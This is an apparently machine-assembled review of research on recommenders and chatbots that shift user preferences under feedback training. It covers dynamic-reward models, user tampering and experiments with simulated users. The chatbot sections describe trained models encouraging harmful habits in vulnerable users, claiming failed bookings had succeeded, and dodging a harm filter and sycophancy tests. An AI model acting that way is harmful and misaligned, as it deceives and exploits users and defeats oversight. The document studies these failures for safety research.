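All of this assumes a particular direction of drift. If the user instead tired of her favourite, so that each showing closed a tenth of the remaining gap between her taste and 0.3, her taste would fall from 0.6 to 0.40 in ten steps.

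Preferences drifted fastest in the simulations when the recommender ranked items by how quickly the user's interest in them would grow. This rule also collects the most clicks in the long run. A recommender scored on clicks over months can therefore gain a lot from drift that would gain it nothing if it were scored on correct guesses.

### Rewards for changing people

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that stays fixed. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is

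$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of situations, $A$ the set of actions and $\Theta$ the set of states of mind the person could be in. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, so the system's action can affect both. $R_\theta$ is the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would give to a step.

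Two states of mind can give the same step different scores, so the designer has to decide whose score counts. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks makes this decision by default. Each click comes from the user as she is at that moment, so over a horizon of $H$ steps the system maximises

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H).$$

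Carroll and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a user called Bob. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. In his original state, Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

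If the system influences Bob at every step, the first step gives a reward of $-100$ and each later step gives $100$, for a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$. Doing nothing gives a total of $10H$.

| Steps counted | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob scores higher over any horizon longer than two steps, because the original Bob gives only one score and the influenced Bob gives all the others. The original Bob would object to being influenced, even on behalf of his future self, since he never wants to see such content, whatever he comes to believe.

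Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two states of mind and a predictable, irreversible change between them. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, then every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon includes the change. This is because any loss from changing the person happens once, while the extra reward accumulates with every later step. For example, if the change loses 500 points and then adds one point per step, the loss is recovered after 500 steps.

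### Freezing the reward model

A developer could instead learn Bob's preferences at the start and use them to score every later step. The sum becomes $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where $\theta_0$ is his initial state of mind. Every conspiracy video scores −100, however much Bob might come to enjoy it, so the system does best by not showing him any, however far ahead it plans. Training against a fixed reward model resembles this when the model reflects one person's preferences at one time.

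The result is much less attractive if the developer asks Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The frozen scores then favour showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If Bob changed his mind by chance, the optimal strategy would be to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the reward model from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answers again.

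An assistant that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can still change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that goes by his initial ambition urges him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him on because it still goes by that ambition. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives, including scoring by the present self and scoring by the initial self.

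### How far ahead the system looks

Shortening the horizon can prevent influence in two ways. First, training that counts only five steps can't produce a strategy that takes ten. Second, even when the system could influence someone in time, the horizon may end before the gains outweigh the losses, as it does for Bob at two steps.

But an optimiser with a short horizon also doesn't count the reward it loses later by influencing the user. Suppose a misleading headline earns 3 points now but makes the user trust the site less, so that each later recommendation earns 1 point. Honest headlines earn 2 points every time. The misleading headline scores higher over one step, by 3 points to 2, but honest headlines score higher over three steps, by 6 points to 5.

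According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this kind of clickbait. They warn that longer horizons could reward other strategies, such as building a compulsive habit over many sessions. The example is hypothetical, and they consider it an open question whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that chooses one video at a time but aims to increase watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. They argue that repeatedly retraining the recommender on the results of its own choices should bring its behaviour gradually closer to that of a system that plans ahead.

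### Incentives that training can uncover

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a short-sighted system can come to act as if it were far-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A news recommender whose score depends on predicting clicks can raise that score by predicting better. It can also make its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

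Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. A present incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. For example, an algorithm that receives no information about how today's recommendation affects tomorrow's users has a hidden incentive to change those users.

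Carroll and colleagues define "incentive" more broadly than Krueger and colleagues. By their definition, a system has an incentive to influence a person whenever every optimal strategy would make the person's state of mind develop differently than if the system did nothing. This includes influence that is only a side effect. The recommender that moved a taste from 0.6 to 0.86 would therefore have an incentive, even though it gained nothing from the change, whereas it would have none by Krueger and colleagues' definition.

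Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests to find out when hidden incentives show up in a program's behaviour. In one, a program chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. This represents working today to make a user easier to please tomorrow. A program that counts only the points from the present step should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted programs almost never did.

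This changed when the researchers added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains several programs side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. A program that happened to cooperate put itself in a better position, so it scored well and the method copied it. Cooperation often spread, especially in large populations, although each program still learned only from its immediate reward.

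The same behaviour can arise without an outer loop of this kind. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation came straight after earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher. It then credited the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

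Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases the user's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and it also made users' interests change faster and further. Because the simulation was built so that interests drift, the experiment is evidence about how the training method affects that drift. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, interests drifted less with population-based training than with ordinary training.

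The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of any change it makes goes to another program. This removed most of the cooperation in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news recommender. A company is running something like an outer loop by hand if it tries several versions of a recommender on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the best monthly figures. If each group stays with one version all month, that version's figures include the effects of any changes it made to its users.

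### From an optimum to a changed person

The argument about Bob describes the best possible strategy, which training may never find. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories at random on 1% of steps and compares only complete runs of three steps. It will find the best run about once in a million tries. Algorithms that estimate the value of each state separately depend less on chance, but they still have to keep exploring after the −100 at the start. Carroll and colleagues also assume that everyone's scores and the way states of mind change are already known. A real system would have to learn both from limited data.

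The scores are assumed. If the original Bob scored conspiracy theories at −1,000, influencing him would still earn more in total, but only from the thirteenth step. If the influenced Bob scored them at 5, influencing him would never earn more, because leaving the original Bob alone earns 10 per step. The conclusion depends on the changed person giving the system more reward than the original did, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

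Carroll and colleagues defend their numbers as plausible answers from someone asked to score each option. They also consider the reply that Bob should object more strongly when the horizon is longer, since he has more to lose. But the influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and the two would keep raising their scores indefinitely.

In another example from the same paper, the system's gain depends on comparing scores between states of mind. A person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, yet over three steps the system earns 15 points by leaving her alone and 45 (0 + 20 + 25) by influencing her twice and then stopping. It gains because she scores both options higher after being influenced.

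That gain would disappear if the scores came from comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model only differences between scores matter, so a reward model fitted separately to each state of mind would learn only that being left alone is 5 points better. It could equally record the second pair of scores as 5 and 0, and then influencing her would earn nothing extra. Clicks and minutes of viewing count the same whatever state of mind produced them, so the argument is stronger for a recommender that maximises clicks than for a chatbot trained on comparisons.

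Even if training finds the optimal strategy, that strategy may not change anyone's preferences. In the model, one round of conspiracy theories converts Bob because the transition rule is defined that way. A real person might be bored, or annoyed enough to close the app. Experiments are needed to measure how easily people's preferences change.

The model also doesn't determine whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues use exactly the same numbers for Diana as for Bob. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa when an AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. She resents the nudge, but once she is moving she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer.

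### Drift with a rational user

In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) claims that some drift remains even when the user reasons perfectly, and calls this "structural drift". The claim rests on a simulation by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

In that simulation, an undecided user wants to know which of two answers to a factual question is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, leaning towards the answer she thinks more likely, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks true evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making it up if necessary.

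The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence. Each item of evidence is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the answer it supports is true than if it is false. One item in favour of the false answer therefore moves her from 50% to 60% confidence in it, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. She passes 99% once the items for the false answer outnumber those against it by twelve. As she grows more confident, she voices that answer more often and so receives more support for it.

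When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic on average, more users became that confident than with an impartial chatbot. Evidence made up without regard to the user's opinion had a smaller effect, which suggests that the feedback between opinion and reply is part of the cause.

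These users were rational in a limited sense, since they wrongly assumed the chatbot was impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated users who knew that it might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. These informed users were misled much less, and they could detect very frequent flattery, but moderate sycophancy still misled some of them. Restricting the chatbot to true statements didn't remove the risk, because it could still choose which truths to mention.

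In this simulation, the user's belief drifts. A user who becomes convinced that vaccines are dangerous may cancel her vaccination appointment while caring about her health as much as before. The chatbot gains nothing from her believing one answer rather than another, because it aims only to support her latest statement. In that respect it resembles the recommender that gained nothing from strengthening a taste.

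Yao uses "drift" in yet another sense. A chatbot guesses what the user wants from the whole conversation, and its earlier guesses stay in the conversation and shape later ones, so its replies depend less and less on what she has just written. In the main example, an exhausted user keeps refusing to write a report for her manager, and the chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. For most of the exchange she still wants to go to bed, so her preference hasn't changed and the chatbot has misjudged it. She eventually gives in, but we can't tell from the example whether her preferences changed or she only came to believe that she would lose her job if she didn't write the report.

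The simulation by Chandra and colleagues gives little support to this account. Its sycophantic chatbot always identifies the user's latest opinion correctly and responds to exactly that opinion, so its replies never become detached from her current message. Yao acknowledges that the framework is qualitative and that no controlled experiment has tested it.

The simulation wouldn't settle the question for preferences either, because Bayes' rule covers how evidence should change a belief, not how repeated exposure should change a taste. A user could weigh all the evidence perfectly and still have their preference move from 0.6 to 0.86 in ten showings.

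## Simulations of recommenders and chatbots trained on user feedback

Researchers can train systems on simulated users to test whether ordinary training produces the strategies described in these formal arguments. They can read a simulated user's preferences directly, which they can't do with a person, and they can expose the same user to several systems. But they have to decide in advance how the users respond, so a simulation can't show how easily real people change.

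Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on feedback from simulated users and tracked those users' preferences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots the same way in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and tracked what the chatbots said and how highly the simulated users rated it.

### Forecasting a shift from old logs

A platform that deploys a new recommender to see how it shifts preferences finds out only after the shift has happened. Carroll and colleagues therefore wanted to forecast the shift from logs of earlier recommenders. In their model, each user has a hidden state, which contains her current preferences and anything else that affects how they develop. The platform sees only the feeds it showed her and the items she picked. Each feed may alter her hidden state, and her current preferences influence what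 she picks next.

The platform doesn't know the rules by which the state changes, so it can't use standard probability theory to infer preferences from picks. Carroll and colleagues instead trained a neural network to approximate that inference. The network takes a user's past feeds and picks and estimates the probability of each possible set of preferences at the next step. The logs don't contain her true preferences to check this against, so the researchers used an assumed choice rule, in which the chance of a pick grows with $e^{\beta u \cdot x}$, to turn the estimate into a prediction of her next pick. Training compares that prediction with her actual pick. A network that predicts picks well over many steps should have learned something about how preferences change.

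To forecast the effect of an undeployed recommender, the platform runs it against the network:

1. The new recommender chooses a feed, given the user's history.
2. The network estimates her preferences and simulates a pick from that feed.
3. The platform adds the feed and the simulated pick to her history, and repeats the process.

Averaging many such runs gives the expected path of her preferences. These forecasts start from her current preferences, which an earlier recommender may already have shifted. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate her initial preferences from her later picks. The platform can then estimate how her preferences would have developed if she had used a different recommender from the first day.

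### Simulated users on a circle

Checking such forecasts requires knowing users' true preferences, so the study used simulated users. Each user's preference and each item is a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they match, 0 when they are 90° apart and −1 when they are opposite. All the users' preferences started near 130°.

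The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. After each feed, a user expects future feeds to contain even more of whatever was common in the last one. If the last feed was 60% one type of item and 40% another, she expects 77% and 23% in future. She then tends to adopt preferences that would make the expected feed more enjoyable, though she gives nine tenths of the weight to her current preferences. A recommender can therefore change her preferences by filling her feed with one kind of item.

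The recommender can also benefit from shifting users' preferences, because users in some parts of the circle choose more consistently. The consistency parameter $\beta$ is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If a feed contains equal amounts of a perfect match and its opposite, a user at 80° picks the match 88% of the time, and a user at 270° picks it almost every time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this set-up so that a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

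With random feeds, the users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly towards 80°. A far-sighted recommender, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many steps, gathered them tightly around 270°. A myopic one, which optimised only for the next pick, pushed them the same way but less strongly. This fits the formal result that a system can shift preferences without planning to, and that planning ahead makes the shift larger.

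The forecasts worked well on these users. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. On histories it hadn't seen, it estimated preferences almost as accurately as an exact calculation that used the true rules of change. It remained fairly accurate with a somewhat wrong choice rule. It also reproduced the drift under random feeds, although no recommender in its training data was purely random.

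That last test was easier than it sounds. Half of the training histories came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, so the network had seen feeds very similar to random ones. A platform that has only shown narrow, personalised feeds would have less relevant data for estimating the same baseline.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) sorts research by whether its rules of preference change come from existing theories or are learned from data, and puts this method in the second group. The network did learn from data, but the data came from simulated users who followed a rule taken from a theory. The network's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that real users' preferences would be as easy to forecast.

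### A penalty for leaving the safe region

A platform that can forecast preference shifts still has to decide which ones to avoid. Carroll and colleagues chose two paths that they considered reasonably safe and treated distance from those paths as a warning sign, without trying to define a harmful shift. On one path, the user keeps her initial preferences, $u_0$. The other is the "natural shift", the path $u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$ that her preferences would take if recommendations were random.

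They measure the distance by asking how much less the user would have valued her picks if her preferences had followed the safe path:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\mathrm{safe}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the item she picked and $u_t$ her actual preferences. The penalised recommender maximises engagement, $\sum_t \mathbb{E}[x_t \cdot u_t]$, minus a share of each distance. If that share is one third, the total simplifies, apart from a constant factor, to

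$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}\big].$$

Each pick is therefore scored three times: against the user's current preferences, her initial ones and those she would have developed with random feeds.

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, and she picks an item at 270°. With random feeds, her preferences would have drifted to 80°. The pick scores 1 by her current preferences, −0.77 by her initial ones and −0.98 by the random-feed baseline, for a total of −0.75. If her preferences had stayed at 130° and she had picked an item there, the scores would have been 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64. Engagement is the same in both cases, so training a recommender on engagement alone would not favor the second.

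The researchers trained four recommenders and averaged each score over 1,000 simulated histories. The totals differ slightly from the sums of the columns because of rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random baseline | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
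| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49. But judged by the users' initial preferences, what they picked was worth nothing on balance. Adding the penalty to the recommender that planned ahead raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28.

The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the combined score, so the rise in that score shows mainly that the training worked. The separate columns show that the users' picks would have suited their earlier selves much better. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the two safe paths are good standards. Engagement fell by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight. That is more than the whole gain from planning ahead, so a company that cared only about engagement would do better with the myopic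 recommender and no penalty.

These results assume that the platform can train on the users themselves and read their true preferences. In a more realistic version, the researchers used the forecasting network both to train the recommenders and to score them. The penalised recommender's actual combined score was 15.52, close to the forecast of 15.15. The unpenalised one, which shifted preferences most, scored 3.36, less than half the forecast of 7.17. The network ranked the two correctly, but a platform that used such forecasts to decide whether a recommender is acceptable, rather than which of two is better, could be badly misled.

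The penalty also applies to welcome changes. A user who grew to love a difficult kind of music through well-chosen recommendations would move away from both safe paths. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a drawback of caution and suggest that a platform investigate unusual shifts before judging them. They also warn that relying on initial preferences alone would risk reward lock-in.

The simulated users also couldn't leave, and had to pick something from every feed, however little they liked the options. Real users can close the app, so a recommender that showed them unwelcome content until their preferences changed would risk losing them.

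More recent simulations often use language models to simulate the users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a written profile, a record of recent choices and a longer history, and a language model periodically rewrites the profile based on the user's choices. This allows richer changes than movement around a circle, but the rule behind those changes is harder to inspect because it depends on how the language model rewrites the profile.

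### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that changed different users in different ways, unlike the recommender on the circle, which moved everyone in the same direction. It recommended 30 political posts to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned a point for every click. It used Q-learning to learn from five kinds of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing.

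Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulated users' preferences to change by one rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, so it rises on average. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, becoming more likely on average to click on right-wing posts. The rule is loosely based on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

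The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It first showed a mixture of posts that revealed which side the user was on, then mainly posts from the opposing side, which she rarely clicked on. It spent the second half of the session showing posts from her own side. It used the same strategy with new users whose click rates had not appeared in training, but not with the centrist user, whom the rule of change doesn't affect.

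A small calculation shows why the middle phase increases total clicks. A strongly left-wing user in the simulation clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing post multiplied her interest in left-wing posts by 1.1, six right-wing posts would get only 0.6 clicks but raise her click rate on left-wing posts to 71%. The remaining 24 posts, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks.

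Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect users' preferences. This excludes influence that is only a side effect, as does the definition of an incentive that Krueger and colleagues use.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple recommender that picked sources at random for the first ten posts, then used only the source with the highest click rate. It earned similar rewards. They conclude that Q-learning settled on tampering even though a safer strategy was available. But about a third of the simple recommender's random posts came from the opposing side, so it also benefited from some accidental polarisation. A fairer comparison would be with a recommender that never showed opposing posts to partisan users.

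The simulation models only a change in click rates. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but their "polarised" left-wing user simply becomes more likely to click on left-wing posts and no less likely to click on right-wing ones. The result also depends on the assumption that opposing posts polarise users. If those posts made users more moderate, the middle phase would lose clicks and training would not reinforce it.

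### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users at almost no cost. Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot would learn from such ratings if some users rewarded harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training.

A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, but DPO trains on pairs of answers, so the researchers replaced it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a related method that makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely. In each round, the current chatbot talked to simulated users, the users rated the conversations, and training on the ratings produced the chatbot for the next round.

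The simulated users were also language models. Williams and colleagues told a model to take the user's point of view and rate the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. If the model was evenly split between 8 and 9, the reply scored 8.5. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers had tried asking for thumbs directly, but the models were bad at giving them as infrequently as people do.

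They built four settings, with about 128,000 different openings between them:

- In therapy-style conversations, a user described a harmful habit or impulse, such as gambling or theft, and wanted support for it.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to reserve a ticket, table or room with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it.
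- In advice conversations, a user was unsure whether to try something risky. If she went ahead, the simulation gave her a good experience, which could raise her later ratings.
- In political conversations, a user asked a question that revealed her own views.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully in all four settings, and it became more extreme as training went on. It encouraged the harmful habits, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of what users were considering and agreed with even the most extreme political views. Training had a similar effect on three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

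None of this required the chatbot to plan far ahead. Conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two replies. When the researchers tried up to ten replies, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. A chatbot that tells a user what she already wants to hear doesn't have to make up for an early loss, as the system that showed Bob conspiracy theories did.

### A susceptible minority

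Most people in a therapy-style conversation probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in that setting into a susceptible group, which rated such encouragement highly, and a group that preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes about each user, much like the profiles that deployed chatbots keep. The notes implied that susceptible users were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

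The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and give the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Changing the character traits in an otherwise nearly identical description of the same person was enough to switch the chatbot from one kind of reply to the other.

A made-up example shows why training favours this pattern. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 7.92, one that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. A company tracking average satisfaction would hardly notice the 0.1-point gain from targeting susceptible users. But training works on individual conversations, and in those with susceptible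 users, encouragement is rated 9 and sound advice only 4.

The researchers worried that a word like "gullible" had made the task too easy, so they tried other cues with an even mix of susceptible and other users. In one version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the original notes, possibly because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

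The chatbot did this with one shared model, trained on everyone's ratings, and no separate model or embedding for each user. The model learned to respond to whatever information predicted a good rating. Personalisation is supposed to work this way, but the result was harmful because some users rewarded harmful responses.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy-style conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. One possible reason is that such examples teach a model how to treat people in general, and a model can learn this while still treating a recognisable minority differently.

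The other approach was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tested four versions: a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case.

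In the booking conversations, filtering changed how the chatbot deceived users. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had gone through, it began talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this, although its input included the failed tool call and an explicit statement that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. Users would have discovered a false confirmation when they tried to travel, but those who decide to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed.

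In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, and what remained was mostly harmless or borderline. Training on what remained still produced a chatbot whose unfiltered replies were often harmful. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might have caught more of the subtle steering in the booking conversations, but it wouldn't necessarily have helped in the therapy-style and political ones, where the harmful behavior came from examples that looked acceptable individually.

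### Why sycophancy tests missed it

The researchers then gave the trained chatbots two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test measures whether a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics become kinder when the user says she likes the work. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes unfinished sentences.

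Chatbots that had become harmful with every user often scored about the same as before training. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. A quiz question contains no sign that the person asking is dependent on the chatbot, so the test never triggers the harmful behaviour. The test's subject matter is also very different from that of the training conversations. The harmful behaviour spread to new topics and sometimes between settings, but not to trivia and poems. For example, a chatbot trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings.

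Adding safety data to the training made the tests more misleading. Chatbots trained with it scored better on some of the tests than those trained without it, but behaved nearly as harmfully in the therapy-style conversations.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers let it write private notes before answering, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a reviewer looking for openly stated bad intentions would rarely have found any. The researchers had to use a very insistent prompt to get detailed notes, and such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

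A test for targeting could compare a chatbot's responses to the same request from people who differ only in their vulnerability. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to study chatbots that a business had secretly told to push a product or option. They found that 12 of 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. This behaviour came from instructions rather than from training on ratings, but the same kind of test would work for both.

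### Higher ratings without changed preferences

Of these simulations, only the one by Carroll and colleagues on recommenders tracks preferences separately from behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans track the chance of a click. Williams and colleagues measure the chatbot's replies and the ratings it receives, but not whether users' preferences changed.

The therapy-style and political conversations couldn't have shown a change in preferences, because they ended after one reply. The user arrived with a wish or an opinion and rated the chatbot highly for endorsing it. In the booking conversations, the user gave a good rating because she wrongly believed she had a ticket, but this belief didn't change how much she wanted to travel.

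The advice conversations come closest to showing a change in the user. A language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply, and training the chatbot raised that estimate considerably. This is a change in simulated behaviour, but not necessarily in preferences. A user who went ahead because the chatbot left out the risks may have had the same preferences but worse information.

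So the study is evidence that training on ratings can produce manipulation, but it provides little evidence on whether such training changes users' preferences. This matters for remedies because a penalty on changes in preference, like the one for recommenders, wouldn't stop a chatbot from encouraging a gambler who already wants to gamble.

### How far to trust the simulated users

Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their settings are unrealistic, since booking tools fail every time and risky choices reliably turn out well. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because their result doesn't depend on the typical user. If training can target 2% of users, the result requires only that a few people reward harmful answers and that something in the conversation identifies them.

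That is a reasonable argument about what could happen, but real feedback is also much sparser than in the simulation, where every conversation received a rating. If 2% of real users are susceptible and one conversation in a hundred gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, only one conversation in 5,000 would have a rating from a susceptible user. A service with ten million conversations would still collect 2,000 of these, though they would be mixed with ratings that people gave for unrelated reasons. The simulation doesn't show whether training would pick up the pattern under those conditions.

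A simulated user's rating is also correct by definition, since there is no person behind it who might disagree. On a real service, people's reactions can differ from the predicted ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a series of chatbots Meta developed for social conversation. One version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons when a reward model judged their replies to real users' messages, but when Meta tried it on real users, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. A strategy that gets high ratings from a language model playing a gambler might likewise fail with an actual gambler.

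Developers may train chatbots directly on simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training an assistant to maximise the average rating a simulated user gives over a whole conversation. If the simulated users reward flattery more than real people do, the assistant may learn to flatter people who would rather not be flattered.

Later evidence from real people supports some of the simulation results. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human judgements made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In *PRISM-X*, training on real people's ratings made a model more sycophantic, although simulated users predicted individual participants' choices poorly. OpenAI also withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users too much. None of these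 cases involves a chatbot that singles out a vulnerable minority. That remains the most worrying simulation result and the one with the least support from human data.

A chatbot that tries to manipulate people may not succeed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, how much the beliefs and behaviour of the people talking to it change. The second measurement came from experiments in which participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model.

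## What real people's ratings teach a language model

To find out what real people reward, researchers have to train a chatbot on their ratings and let people judge the result. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues did this in *PRISM-X*, where the same people supplied the ratings and judged the new models.

The ratings came from an earlier project called PRISM. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Each participant typed a message, rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model whose answer they rated highest. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. In September 2025, 530 of the participants returned to try models trained on those ratings.

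### Four models compared blind

The participants compared four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The second was a copy that the researchers tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings with ordinary DPO. The third was tuned with P-DPO, which adds a learned embedding for each participant. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its prompt. For about half of the participants, the fourth model was a larger version of Llama.

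Participants had four rounds of conversation: one on any topic, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed one message, saw an answer from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with base |
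|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

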